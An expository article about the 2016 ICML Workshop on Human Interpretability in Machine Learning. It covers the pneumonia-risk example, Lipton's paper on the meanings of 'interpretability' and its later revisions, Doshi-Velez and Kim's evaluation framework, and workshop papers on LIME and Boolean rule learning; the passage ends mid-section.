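# WHI 2016: the first ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning

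## The workshop: organisers, speakers and papers

The 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI 2016) took place in New York on 23 June 2016. Its subject was interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a machine-learning model or its outputs. Researchers disagree about what such understanding requires, and one workshop paper argued that they had been using the word "interpretability" without agreeing on its meaning. The workshop had five invited speakers, and its proceedings list 24 short papers.

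The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the field's main annual conferences. ICML's *Call for Papers* (2016) scheduled the 33rd meeting for 19 to 24 June, with one day of tutorials, three of main sessions and two of workshops. A workshop is a small side meeting on a single theme, which researchers propose and run themselves. The requirements for papers are lower than at the main conference. Another workshop on the same day, on multi-view representation learning, required only a two-page abstract and welcomed summaries of published work as well as work in progress with preliminary results (ICML, 2016). Acceptance at a workshop is therefore good evidence of what researchers were working on, but much weaker evidence that their results are correct.

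### The pneumonia model

A medical case shows why anyone would want to look inside a model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), recalled a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one of the project's two datasets they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5.)

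Another system in the project learned explicit if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but the researchers could read what it had learned. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate below that of the general population. But using the rule to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because it would have marked these patients as safe to send home when their lower risk depended on hospital treatment.

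The rule system was a readable model, one simple enough for a person to inspect directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The neural networks were black boxes: people could see the inputs and outputs but could not follow the workings in between. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, though nobody could inspect them to check. They could fix that error, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about errors they had not found. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women may also have received aggressive care, and that the network would then have recommended sending them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing a single weight.

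More testing of the usual kind would not have helped much. Researchers normally test a model on patients whose records they held back from training. The asthma patients in that group had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that rated asthma as protective would have scored better on the test.

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. It has the form

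g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (death or survival), each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, and g is a fixed function that converts a probability into a score. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one fact, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, and a reader can view it as a heat map. Because the model only adds these pieces together, an expert can examine any one of them separately and correct it.

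The team trained the model on 9,847 pneumonia patients, with 46 facts about each, and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. Two more graphs looked suspicious because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care explained these patterns too, but settling the question required medical knowledge as well as the graphs, and they left it to further investigation.

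The readable model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees, which are hard to read) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, so the readable model roughly matched them. This is evidence against the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular hospital records, where all the methods scored similarly anyway. The model's readability is also open to question, because it has 56 graphs, and going through them all takes a doctor much more work than reading a short list of rules.

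### Organisers and speakers

The workshop was one of twelve that ICML scheduled for 23 June. It had a sixth-floor room called Central Park at Microsoft, while most of the others met in hotels around Times Square. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists three organisers: Been Kim of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. Kim came to the subject through a doctorate at MIT. According to a biography at Stanford Law School, Kim's earlier work included interpretable latent variable models, which explain data through hidden categories, and applications ranging from recipes to crime records.

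The organisers' stated goal was "to bring together researchers who study interpretable machine learning". They wanted to meet in 2016 because advances in large-scale optimisation and Bayesian inference had made new black-box models possible, especially deep learning, and researchers were starting to use the same advances to build interpretable models. The organisers invited work on readable models, visual analytics and methods for interpreting black boxes, including post-hoc explanations. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced after training, and it may not describe how the model computed that output. In the asthma case, a doctor could see the faulty rule in a readable model, but would have to trust that a post-hoc explanation was faithful to the model.

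The invited speakers were Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach. The surviving record has no titles or abstracts for their talks, so what they said is unknown, though their earlier work can suggest why the organisers chose them.

Caruana's pneumonia study had appeared the year before. Athey, an economist, had developed "causal trees" with Guido Imbens, which are decision trees that group people by how well a treatment works for them, in a form a policymaker can read. Feldman, a cognitive scientist, had published experiments in 2000 on how people learn concepts defined by logical rules. People found a concept harder to learn when the shortest formula for it was longer, a finding directly relevant to how complicated a rule a person can take in. Liang worked on programs that translate a question in ordinary English into a logical formula, which people can inspect,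 and run it against a database. Wallach had worked on topic models, which sort documents by theme, and had helped develop an automatic measure of whether the themes would make sense to a human expert. Some years later, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Vaughan and Wallach called intelligibility a "fundamentally human-centered concept" with no single solution for every case.

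Athey also gave a keynote at the main conference, three days before the workshop, on causal inference for policy evaluation. The two talks are easy to confuse, but the keynote is not evidence of what Athey said at the workshop. An attendee's *Notes on ICML 2016* (2016) describe one experiment from the keynote. People clicked the top Google result 25% of the time and the third result 7% of the time, but when the experimenters moved the best result to third place, people still clicked it 12% of the time. The experiment separated the effects of position and quality, and both mattered.

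### The 24 papers

Varshney posted the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* online on 8 July 2016 and revised them on 27 July. Each paper is about five pages long. Judging by their titles, most present a method or a tool, and only a few mainly make an argument. The papers sort roughly into six groups, with some overlap.

- **Readable models.** One paper learns short logical rules for classification. Another, by Haizi Yu and colleagues, extracts rules of musical composition.
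- **Explanations of black boxes.** Satoshi Hara and Kohei Hayashi sought a simpler stand-in for a large collection of decision trees. Another paper makes the case for explanation methods that are model-agnostic, meaning that they need only a model's inputs and outputs and so work on any model.
- **Visual and interactive tools.** Josua Krause, Adam Perer and Enrico Bertini used visual analytics to examine predictive models. Abram Handler and colleagues highlighted words in a text to show what a language model had picked up.
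- **Applications.** William Souillard-Mandar and colleagues built interpretable models for a test in which patients draw a clock face, which doctors use to screen for cognitive decline. Seyed Mostafa Kia and Andrea Passerini wrote about decoding brain activity.
- **Position papers.** The best known is the one on the meaning of "interpretable".
- **Law.** A single paper takes up the European Union's new data protection regulation and asks whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

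One of the 24 papers on the list was presented at a different ICML workshop, according to the preprint server arXiv. That workshop, #data4good, was on machine learning for social good and met on 24 June. Varshney was also one of its organisers, which may be why the paper is on the list.

### Work before 2016

People had been asking for understandable models for more than twenty years, mostly under the name of comprehensibility. On 26 July 1994 the French computer scientist Yves Kodratoff gave a lecture in Vienna on industrial uses of machine learning. In *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, Kodratoff (1994) reported that these uses had almost nothing in common except that users everywhere demanded results they could comprehend. He complained that researchers gave "absolute supremacy" to the complexity of algorithms and the accuracy of results. He said they did not understand comprehensibility,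 and that they should stop avoiding the problem and make it an acknowledged research topic. The position papers of 2016 made much the same complaint.

A workshop on the theme followed within about a year. IJCAI's *Registration Brochure* (1995) lists "Machine Learning and Comprehensibility", with Claire Nédellec as the contact, for 19 and 20 August 1995 in Montréal. It was one of 37 workshops, all by invitation only, on the programme of IJCAI, a long-running general conference on artificial intelligence.

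The technical work is just as old. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and uses the outputs to grow a decision tree that approximates the network's behaviour. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik found that the trees were accurate, comprehensible and close to the networks in behaviour. In the vocabulary of 2016 this is a post-hoc explanation, and several later methods also query a model from outside and fit a simpler one to its outputs.

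By the 2010s the word "interpretable" was in use too. Vellido, Martín-Guerrero and Lisboa (2012) wrote *Making machine learning models interpretable* to introduce a special session of nine papers at a neural-network symposium in Bruges in April 2012. They argued that even a sophisticated model is powerless in practice unless human experts can interpret it, and that medical experts in particular would accept only models with few variables and a clear basis for each decision. Several of the session's papers dealt with visualisation, and others turned classifiers into rules or explained a case by comparing it with typical examples. In 2014 Alex Freitas published a position paper on comprehensible classification models, which compared how readable the main types are.

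Researchers in human-computer interaction were pursuing similar aims. The third call for papers for a 2016 CHI workshop on human-centred machine learning invited participants to help build a community and suggested a possible follow-up meeting at a machine-learning conference.

### Two other workshops of 23 June

WHI overlapped that Thursday with another ICML workshop relevant to understanding models, "Visualization for Deep Learning", which met at the Marriott hotel. Its speakers included Martin Wattenberg and Christopher Olah of Google. The organisers listed "improving interpretability of networks" as a topic and asked how to locate the part of a network responsible for a particular output. The workshop accepted papers of up to eight pages but did not include them in the official ICML proceedings (*2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning*, 2016).

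A workshop attendee described one of its papers in some detail in *Notes on ICML 2016*. A single artificial neuron may respond to several different kinds of image. To show them all, the researchers gathered real images that activated the neuron, sorted them into clusters and averaged the images at the centre of each cluster. They then used each average to generate a picture that would activate the neuron strongly. Their aim was different from Caruana's, because they left the network as complicated as it was and tried to find out what its parts respond to.

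The two workshops also shared a paper, which compares where people and neural networks look in a picture when they answer a question about it. Interpretability made little impression on this attendee, who spent the day of the workshop in other rooms and listed the week's trends as one-shot learning, memory networks, causal inference, attention mechanisms, learning to learn and the data-processing system Spark.

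"Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", also at the Marriott, was about how to be confident that a system that has worked well will keep working well when its inputs change. Liang organised it with Jacob Steinhardt, Tom Dietterich, Adrian Weller, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Liang also helped organise a third workshop that day, on optimisation. In *CfP*, the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) set three themes. Two concerned the system's own behaviour, namely robustness to strange inputs and adaptation to change. The third, monitoring, concerned how people can judge for themselves whether a large system is still performing well, and what tools would let them step in when it is not. The doctors in the pneumonia project had faced that question with their neural networks and decided not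 to use them.

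## Lipton's paper on what "interpretable" means

The workshop's best-known paper began as a blog post. In April 2015 Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, published *The Myth of Model Interpretability* on KDnuggets, a data-science news site. He questioned the common belief that simple statistical models such as logistic regression are interpretable while neural networks are black boxes. His example was a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes. If the model uses only a few facts about each patient, a program can pick out the ones that mattered most and turn them into a sentence about sugar intake and body mass. If it uses a million, as models in genomics may, each fact can contribute a little, and a sentence about the top few would misdescribe the model. Single weights can also mislead. Sugar intake ought to raise the predicted risk, but if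 the data also include blood glucose, a much better predictor, training shifts the weight from sugar intake to glucose.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton asked what "interpretability" means, a question the post did not try to settle. He wrote the first version, dated 10 June, for the workshop. He argued that researchers use the word for several distinct ideas, some of which conflict. Calling a model interpretable without specifying the sense therefore conveys very little. Lipton confined the argument to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

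### Four motives

Supervised models are usually trained only to minimise prediction error. Lipton reasoned that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something that prediction error does not measure. For instance, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but ethics and legality are hard to quantify for an algorithm to maximise. Lipton found four motives for wanting interpretability in the literature: trust, causality, transferability and informativeness.

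Trust is the vaguest of these. If it means confidence that the model predicts accurately, then testing its accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It could also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding has no use. Lipton's third reading is confidence that the model will serve the real goals and not just the goal it was trained on. For example, people might trust the predictions of a model used to allocate police officers without trusting that its allocations are ethical or legal.

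Causality matters because training finds associations, while scientists usually want to find causes. A regression may link smoking to lung cancer, but the model alone cannot rule out an unobserved factor that causes both. Examining the model can still suggest hypotheses to test by experiment.

Transferability is about whether a model will work under new conditions, where a good score on held-out data is little assurance. Lipton's example was the pneumonia model and its asthma pattern. He also pointed out that a network can misclassify images altered too slightly for people to notice.

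Informativeness is a motive when a model advises a person who makes the decision. Training reduces error, but a doctor wants evidence. A diagnosis model can provide some by pointing to similar past cases, which would help even if nobody knew how the model worked inside. A scientist looking for causes needs parts of the model to correspond to things in the world, so a method that serves one motive may be useless for another.

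### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divided the proposed remedies into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. He described three forms of transparency: understanding the whole model, understanding its parts, and understanding the algorithm that trained it.

**Simulatability** is the strictest form. A model has it if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A linear model computes

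ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is an input and each w its weight. Most people could do this sum with 20 parameters, Lipton wrote, but few would suggest that anyone could contemplate a thousand at once. "Reasonable" is a vague word, but he thought the vagueness covered only a couple of orders of magnitude. Simulatability therefore depends on a model's size more than its type, and a deep decision tree or a long list of rules can fail the test as badly as a neural network. Caruana's pneumonia model, with its 56 graphs, is a borderline case. A doctor could look up 56 values for one patient and add them, but could hardly keep the whole model in mind.

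**Decomposability** requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might mean "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The pneumonia model does better on this criterion because a doctor can study each graph separately. The requirement on inputs rules out many models whose designers have combined and transformed the raw data.

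Lipton warned against taking even intuitive weights at face value. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. As an invented example, suppose that vaccination halves everyone's risk of flu, from 40% to 20% among 1,000 frail people and from 10% to 5% among 1,000 healthy ones. If 900 of the frail and 100 of the healthy get the vaccine, 185 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 130 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model whose only input is vaccination will give it a positive weight. When frailty is added as an input, the weight turns negative. Both models are easy to read, but a reader who took the first weight for the effect of the vaccine would wrongly conclude that it raises the risk of flu.

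**Algorithmic transparency** concerns training. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning had no such guarantee, and Lipton wrote that researchers did not understand why its training methods worked so well.

Post-hoc explanations come in several kinds. *Text* explanations put a prediction into words, for example using a second model trained to justify the first model's output. *Visualisation* includes saliency maps, which are images showing how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Explanation by example* presents the cases that the model treats as most similar. For example, when a model classifies a tumour as malignant, the doctor could see other tumours that are close to it in the network's internal representation.

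People offer only post-hoc explanations of their decisions. Nobody can trace how a colleague's brain reaches a decision, and the process by which people decide may differ from the process by which they explain it. Lipton saw a contradiction in the literature, since some researchers treated human decision-makers as interpretable but also equated interpretability with transparency, which human brains lack. An advantage of post-hoc methods is that researchers can apply them to an opaque model without making it less accurate.

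### How well the four conclusions hold up

Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. This mostly follows from the definitions, because "strictly" means in every sense, so one exception is enough to refute the claim. A linear model with a thousand inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, though both keep their algorithmic transparency. But a large network is not simulatable either. Whether the network is more interpretable in practice depends on how big a linear model must be to match its accuracy, which Lipton did not measure. He conceded that linear models had the better record in studying the natural world, but said he knew of no theoretical reason for it.

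Lipton's demand that every claim about interpretability define the term follows if the word has several meanings. His evidence that it does was his own reading of the literature. He cited papers that used the word differently but did not count how common each use was.

The third conclusion, that transparency may conflict with the broader aims of AI, needs evidence from each task. Lipton worried that doctors' short-term trust in simple models might get in the way of better health care. If a model must be small enough for a person to step through, it can't do tasks that require a bigger one, but only experiments can show which tasks those are. On the pneumonia data, the readable model lost almost no accuracy. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, described in *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, the more readable model was less accurate. A decision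 tree three levels deep reached 33% accuracy on its training data with five features that people can understand, such as the image's width and its number of corners, while a tree of the same depth reached 50% with raw pixels. The five features were chosen by hand, so better ones might have done as well as the pixels. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that researchers know of no way to make large language models interpretable by design, so there is not yet a readable alternative to compare them with.

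Lipton's last conclusion was that post-hoc explanations can mislead. This is true by definition, since such an explanation need not describe how the model works. How often they mislead is an empirical question, and in 2016 his evidence was about people. Journalists and social scientists had found that admissions decisions officially based on "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. An algorithm that researchers tune until users like its explanations could do the same.

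Evidence from machine learning came later. The LessWrong overview describes a test that compares a trained network's saliency map with one from a network with random weights. If the two look alike, the map mostly reflects the picture and gives little information about the model. The basic gradient method passed, but a popular variant called Guided BackProp failed. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produced images that looked much like the saliency maps.

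### The revisions of 2017 and 2018

Most people who cite the paper cite a later version. Lipton revised it in March 2017. The Association for Computing Machinery published it in the May–June 2018 issue of *ACM Queue* and in the October 2018 issue of its main magazine, *Communications of the ACM*.

The 2017 revision is more sceptical of post-hoc methods. In 2016 Lipton had written that a saliency map conveys which regions of an image a classification depends on most. He now gave "local explanations" their own section and warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. He also described a trade-off that the blog post had only raised as a question. Deep networks can work on raw inputs that people understand, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete, so the choice is frequently between a readable input and an understandable training process. In a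 new closing section, he complained that conferences published papers using "interpretability" in a "quasimathematical" way, and that hardly any of this work helped people contest a decision.

The *Queue* version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) opens with people who want reasons for a decision about a loan, a job or bail. By then Lipton had added a fifth motive to his list, fair and ethical decision-making, because accuracy scores offer little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. He also split simulatability into two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. For example, a full decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has about a million endpoints, but each prediction takes only 20 answers.

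The most important addition was the criticism that researchers had described what form an explanation should take, such as text or an image, but had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred. Lipton also asked who could say which settings of LIME were right when nobody had rigorously defined its goal. In the 2018 article he left out the comparison of 20 parameters with a thousand, the most concrete threshold in the 2016 text, and wrote only that the uncertainty might span "several orders of magnitude".

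### Doshi-Velez and Kim's answer

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is the most influential attempt to define what counts as evidence for a claim about interpretability. Been Kim had co-organised the workshop, and Lipton had thanked Kim for comments on his paper. However, Doshi-Velez and Kim do not cite Lipton, so their paper is better read as a separate answer to the same question than as a reply to his.

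They defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This is broad enough to cover nearly everything Lipton had separated, and the substance of their proposal is how to test interpretability. Much like Lipton, they argued that the need for it comes from incompleteness, meaning that the formal problem leaves out part of what people care about. They distinguished this from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. They held that a system needs no explanation where the problem is complete enough or mistakes do little harm, and gave postal-code sorting, ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance as examples.

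To find out whether an explanation works, they proposed three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output |
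| Functionally grounded | Nobody | None; researchers compute a stand-in for quality | Researchers show that a model uses fewer inputs than its rivals |

The prediction task in the middle row turns Lipton's simulatability into an experiment. Researchers can measure how often people predict the output correctly instead of debating whether a person could follow a thousand parameters. Another human-grounded test asks people which of two explanations is better. Lipton's 2018 objection applies to this test, since people may prefer a plausible explanation that is false. Functionally grounded tests are cheap, but they are meaningful only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks real understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim said so themselves and wanted the levels to inform one another. They also imagined a large table of real tasks against explanation methods, from which researchers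 could learn what makes an explanation useful, but admitted that every cell would be expensive to fill.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly not run such experiments. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers on explaining models from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024, using a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about each paper. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model. These percentages are approximate, because the team agreed with only 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

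### Uptake in alignment writing

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, used Lipton's paper as a guide to the subject. The LessWrong overview calls it the best paper for understanding the different definitions and takes several of its headings from Lipton's categories. It also notes that the k-nearest-neighbours method fits those categories badly. The method labels a new item by looking up the most similar items in its data. Its "parameters" are the entire dataset, perhaps billions of points, so no one could hold the model in mind, yet anybody can understand what it does and see why it gave a particular answer.

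Later papers simplified Lipton's argument when they cited it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) credits him with two paradigms, "post-hoc" and "intrinsic", but takes its definition of interpretability from Doshi-Velez and Kim. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) cites him for defining interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal behaviour. That is close to what Lipton called transparency, but he wrote his paper to show that "interpretability" covered more than that.

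Stephen Casper, who began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* in February 2023, thought the search for a definition was a distraction. In *EIS II*, the second post, Casper recalls that in 2015 a Google image classifier labelled Black people as gorillas, and imagines two researchers trying to fix it. Alice finds the neurons that seem responsible and publishes a detailed account of them, but a fix based on it makes the model label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain few Black people, adds more and retrains, which mostly solves the problem. Casper concludes that engineers should judge an interpretability tool by whether it helps, and compare it with every other tool that might, including plain testing. A commenter pointed out that as of 2018 Google's actual remedy was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.

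Like Lipton, Casper asks what the interpretation is for. A researcher who follows Casper, though, can skip defining "interpretable" and measure the result. This works for a known fault like this one, but it helps less with faults nobody has noticed yet, such as the other errors that worried the pneumonia researchers, because there is no result to measure.

### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

The field still has no agreed definition of interpretability. At ICML 2026, ten years after the workshop, Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus even on what an explanation is. Of the papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined their goal. *GFGE*, a paper from October 2026, finds three incompatible positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some researchers think that a model's transparency is enough to explain its outputs, some think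 that a model can be interpretable without yielding valid explanations, and others use the two words interchangeably.

Researchers disagree about how to classify mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. Moshkovitz and colleagues class it as post-hoc explainability and reserve "interpretable" for models that are simple by design. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats it as a major part of interpretability, which it defines by the form of a model, regardless of the data or the user's knowledge. Lipton's categories don't resolve the disagreement, because the analysis comes after training, like a post-hoc explanation, but is meant to answer the question he assigned to transparency, how the model works.

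Several recent papers try to settle the dispute mathematically. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) starts from the ordinary training problem, which is to choose parameters θ that minimise the error L(f(z; θ), y), and adds the condition that the model f be interpretable to some person h. It acknowledges that what this condition should be is an open question, and offers a theory to answer it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) also proposes a general definition, but finds that checking directly whether a model satisfies it is computationally intractable without further assumptions. The machine-learning researcher Kevin Murphy made an objection in 2023 that applies to both papers. He argued that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will, because what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms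 of Symmetries* (2026) replies that a few formal principles can generate the properties that researchers have described. Even if they can, the field would not have an agreed definition until other researchers adopted those principles.

Everyday usage of "interpretability" may be converging faster than theory. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports on interviews about language technology with people from industry and universities. Of 15 interviewees, 10 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any particular output. They considered "explainability" the broader and less technical word. Most of the interviewees also said the field needed common definitions.

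## Papers on readable models and on explaining black boxes

The pneumonia project gave up its most accurate models because nobody could inspect them. One of the workshop's papers addresses this problem by keeping the black box and explaining its outputs afterwards. Another takes the opposite approach and learns a model short enough to read. A third joins a neural network to a simpler model. The paper that WHI shared with the visualisation workshop tests whether a network's attention to parts of a picture can show how it reached an answer.

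### LIME and the case for model-agnostic explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued that explanations should be separate from the model, mainly for the sake of accuracy. For example, a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative must handle a huge vocabulary and word combinations such as negations. They thought no short list of rules or small decision tree could do this well, and that images and sound posed the same difficulty.

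Explanations that are separate from the model can also suit different readers. Ribeiro and colleagues recalled one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. The designer of a readable model usually has to fix the form and length of its explanations in advance. A model-agnostic method can explain the same model briefly to one person and in detail to another. Its explanations can also refer to words when the model works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A company that replaces its model can keep the same style of explanation and compare the old and new models.

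Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that explanations of single outputs may not give users an understanding of the whole model. The explanations may even conflict, because a flexible model can use the same input differently from case to case. A black box may also be unacceptable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation. Users could improve a model by removing bad inputs, but how to act on explanations in more powerful ways remained unsolved. Ribeiro and colleagues also accepted that a readable model may be preferable when it is just as accurate with a few carefully designed inputs.

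Their own method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the black box near a single input. It solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, Πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

- x is the input to explain, such as a sentence, and ξ(x) is the resulting explanation.
- f is the black box, and f(x) is the probability it gives to a class, such as "positive".
- G is a family of simple models, for example linear models or decision trees, and g is one member of the family.
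- Πₓ measures how close an altered input is to x.
- L measures how badly g matches f around x, with the closest inputs counting most.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the number of words with a non-zero weight. Setting it to infinity above some limit rules out longer explanations.
- "argmin" means the g that makes the total in brackets smallest.

To estimate L, LIME makes altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words. It runs the black box on each copy and weights each result by how close the copy is to the original input.

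An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose a black box scores how positive a phrase is, and LIME tries all four ways of keeping or deleting "not" and "bad". The table compares the black box with two linear models fitted by least squares. One weights the four versions equally, while the other gives the full phrase a weight of 1, each single word ½ and the empty version ¼.

| Words kept | Black box | Linear fit, equal weights | Linear fit, closer versions count more |
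|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The black box follows the formula 0.5 − 0.2 for "not" − 0.4 for "bad" + 1.0 if both are present, so each word alone lowers the score and only the two together raise it. The equally weighted fit is 0.25 + 0.3 for "not" + 0.1 for "bad", and it misses every score by 0.25. Giving more weight to the versions closer to the phrase cuts the error on the phrase itself to 0.11 but leaves a much larger error on the empty version. With either fit, a reader would wrongly conclude that "bad" is a mildly positive word.

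Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem when they used LIME to explain a real network's prediction for the sentence "This is not bad." LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although, as they pointed out, only the two words together were responsible. Their framework offers two remedies. The user can choose a family G that can express combinations, such as decision trees, or can display an explanation only when L indicates that it fits well. Both remedies depend on the user's choice of settings, which Lipton later criticised.

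### Two-level Boolean rules

Su, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, tried to make the model itself readable. Two of the workshop's organisers, Varshney and Malioutov, were co-authors. A two-level rule joins conditions with AND into clauses, and then joins the clauses with OR (or the other way round). One rule they learned diagnoses Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. It predicts the disease if either of these clauses is true:

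- the voice's fractal scaling exponent is above −6.7; or
- the highest vocal frequency is below 236.4 Hz, and the lowest is below 181.0 Hz, and shimmer (variation in loudness) is below 0.0361, and a measure of irregularity called recurrence period density entropy is below 0.480.

A doctor can check the whole rule against a patient in a minute or so, which makes it simulatable in Lipton's sense. Finding such a rule is much harder. The learner must decide, for every possible condition and every clause, whether to include the condition, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Su and colleagues chose the rule that minimises

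(total corrections needed) + θ × (total conditions used)

The number of corrections for a patient is the fewest conditions someone would have to add or remove for the rule to classify that patient correctly. Counting corrections is more informative than counting errors, because it distinguishes a rule that is nearly right from one that is badly wrong and indicates what to repair. θ is the penalty for each condition in the rule. If θ is 2, adding a condition is worthwhile only when it reduces the total number of corrections by more than two.

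Even the one-clause version of this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method always solves it efficiently. The team therefore let each yes-or-no choice take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the search for one clause into a linear program, a standard problem that software solves quickly. They then built the full rule in two ways. *Block coordinate descent* relearns one clause at a time and ignores the positive cases that another clause already accepts. *Alternating minimisation* assigns each positive case to the clause closest to accepting it, relearns all the clauses separately and repeats. In an earlier version of the paper, Su and colleagues (2015) also tried minimising the plain number of errors, but the methods based on corrections generally did better.

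They tested the algorithms on ten public datasets against older programs, including C5.0, which turns decision trees into rules, and RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995. Three of the results, with the average number of conditions in brackets, were:

| Dataset | Block coordinate descent | Alternating minimisation | C5.0 | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray telescope | 17.4% error (11) | 17.0% (22) | 14.1% (367) | 15.1% (110) |
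| Musk molecules | 7.5% (27) | 3.6% (64) | 3.1% (155) | 3.7% (92) |
| Parkinson's voices | 12.8% (8) | 15.9% (13) | 16.4% (17) | 10.7% (6) |

On the telescope data, a rule about one-thirtieth the size of C5.0's was 3.3 percentage points less accurate. RIPPER ranked slightly ahead of both new algorithms on accuracy across the ten datasets, and its rules were larger than theirs mainly on the telescope and musk data.

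Su and colleagues measured readability only by counting conditions, citing experiments on concept learning by Feldman, one of the workshop's speakers. The count can be a poor guide to usefulness. On one dataset of liver patients, both algorithms chose no conditions, so they predicted the same result for everyone and couldn't tell a doctor which patients were ill. Their error rate was still only 28.6%, compared with 30.5% for C5.0, which used about 45 conditions.

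### A neural network joined to a Markov model

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, looked for an approach between building a readable model and explaining a black box. They worked with an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps its memory as a list of numbers, and had it read text one character at a time. A hidden Markov model is simpler. It treats text as the product of a few hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for the next character and the next state, so a reader can look up what each state tends to produce.

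They combined the two in three ways:

- They trained an LSTM and then fitted a Markov model to its memory, which leaves the network unchanged and is a post-hoc explanation.
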